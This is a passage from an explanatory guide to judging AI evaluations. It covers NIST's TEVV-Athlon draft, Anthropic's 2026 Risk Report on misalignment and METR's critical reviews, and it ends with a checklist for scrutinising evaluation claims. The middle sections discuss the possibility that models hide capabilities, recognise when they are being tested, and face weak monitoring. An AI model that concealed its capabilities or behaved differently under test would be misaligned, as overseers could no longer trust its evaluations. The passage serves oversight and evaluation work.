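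The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that insurers and certifiers without technical training may rely on evaluation results. A plain statement of what the team did not test may be more useful to them than extra precision in the scores.

### Starting from an organisation's aims

AI 800-2 covers one kind of test, whereas NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft announced in August, applies to any type of AI system and starts with what an organisation wants to find out. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The organisation builds its own assessment in four stages from "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure.

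An airline that wants a chatbot to handle refunds, for example, might care about correct payments, complaints and staff time. It could run a benchmark of refund rules, simulated conversations with angry customers and a small trial at one airport. Two of these might measure correct payments, so a disagreement between them would suggest that the simulation was unrealistic. If the airline had started with a benchmark, it might never have measured complaints.

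Under the framework, organisations with different aims will build different assessments, so nobody can rank systems by comparing the results. An organisation can also choose aims that its system is sure to meet. The framework therefore works better as a complement to shared benchmarks than as a replacement for them. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

### Accepting a conclusion but not the evidence for it

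Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that misalignment in the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe. The company divided the argument into eight numbered claims, one of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also listed ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This layout lets reviewers accept one claim while doubting another.

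Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's analysis for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as the report had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

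The conclusion that a risk is low can be probably right even when the tests add little support for it. Suppose a reviewer starts out 90% sure that a risk is low. The developer's tests would give reassuring results 95% of the time if the risk were low, but also 80% of the time if it were high. After seeing reassuring results, the reviewer should be only about 91% sure. If the conclusion rests on the model's limited capabilities, the reviewer also has to reconsider it for each more capable model.

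METR had already reached a similar judgement about the February edition, saying in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Readers also need to know what a reviewer saw and who controlled publication. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence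 it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on its word.

### A list for judging another team's evaluation

1. Ask for the decision rule and proof of when the team wrote it. If the rule came after the results, treat the verdict as a suggestion to test again.

2. Rewrite the headline claim using only what the items tested. "More honest" may turn out to mean "less likely to give in to one sentence".

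3. Read some items and answers, including ones the models passed. Even 20 random items without a fault are compatible with a defect rate of up to 14%.

4. Find out who or what scored the answers, and how often people agreed with the scores for each model separately. Check whether the judge is related to one of the models.

5. Look for an interval around the difference between the models. Check that the team didn't count repeated runs or near-identical questions as independent.

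6. If the claim is "no worse", look for a margin set in advance. "No significant difference" may only mean that the test was too small.

7. Check that both models had the same attempts, tools and tuning effort. For a claim about efficiency, ask about the cost of data, failed runs and later training.

8. Ask how many models, prompts and scoring rules the team tried, and ask to see the results it discarded.

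9. Look at the worst wording, the worst-served group of users and the most severe failure as well as the average.

10. Ask how the team checked whether the models had trained on the items or could recognise the test. A statement that no model mentioned being tested is not enough.

11. Ask whether the team tested the product that people will use, with its real instructions and tools, and whether any results from real use agree with the test.

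12. Find out who paid for the evaluation, who could block or redact it, and which evidence outsiders have seen.

13. Ask what result would have led the team to the opposite decision. If nobody can name one, the decision did not depend on the evaluation.
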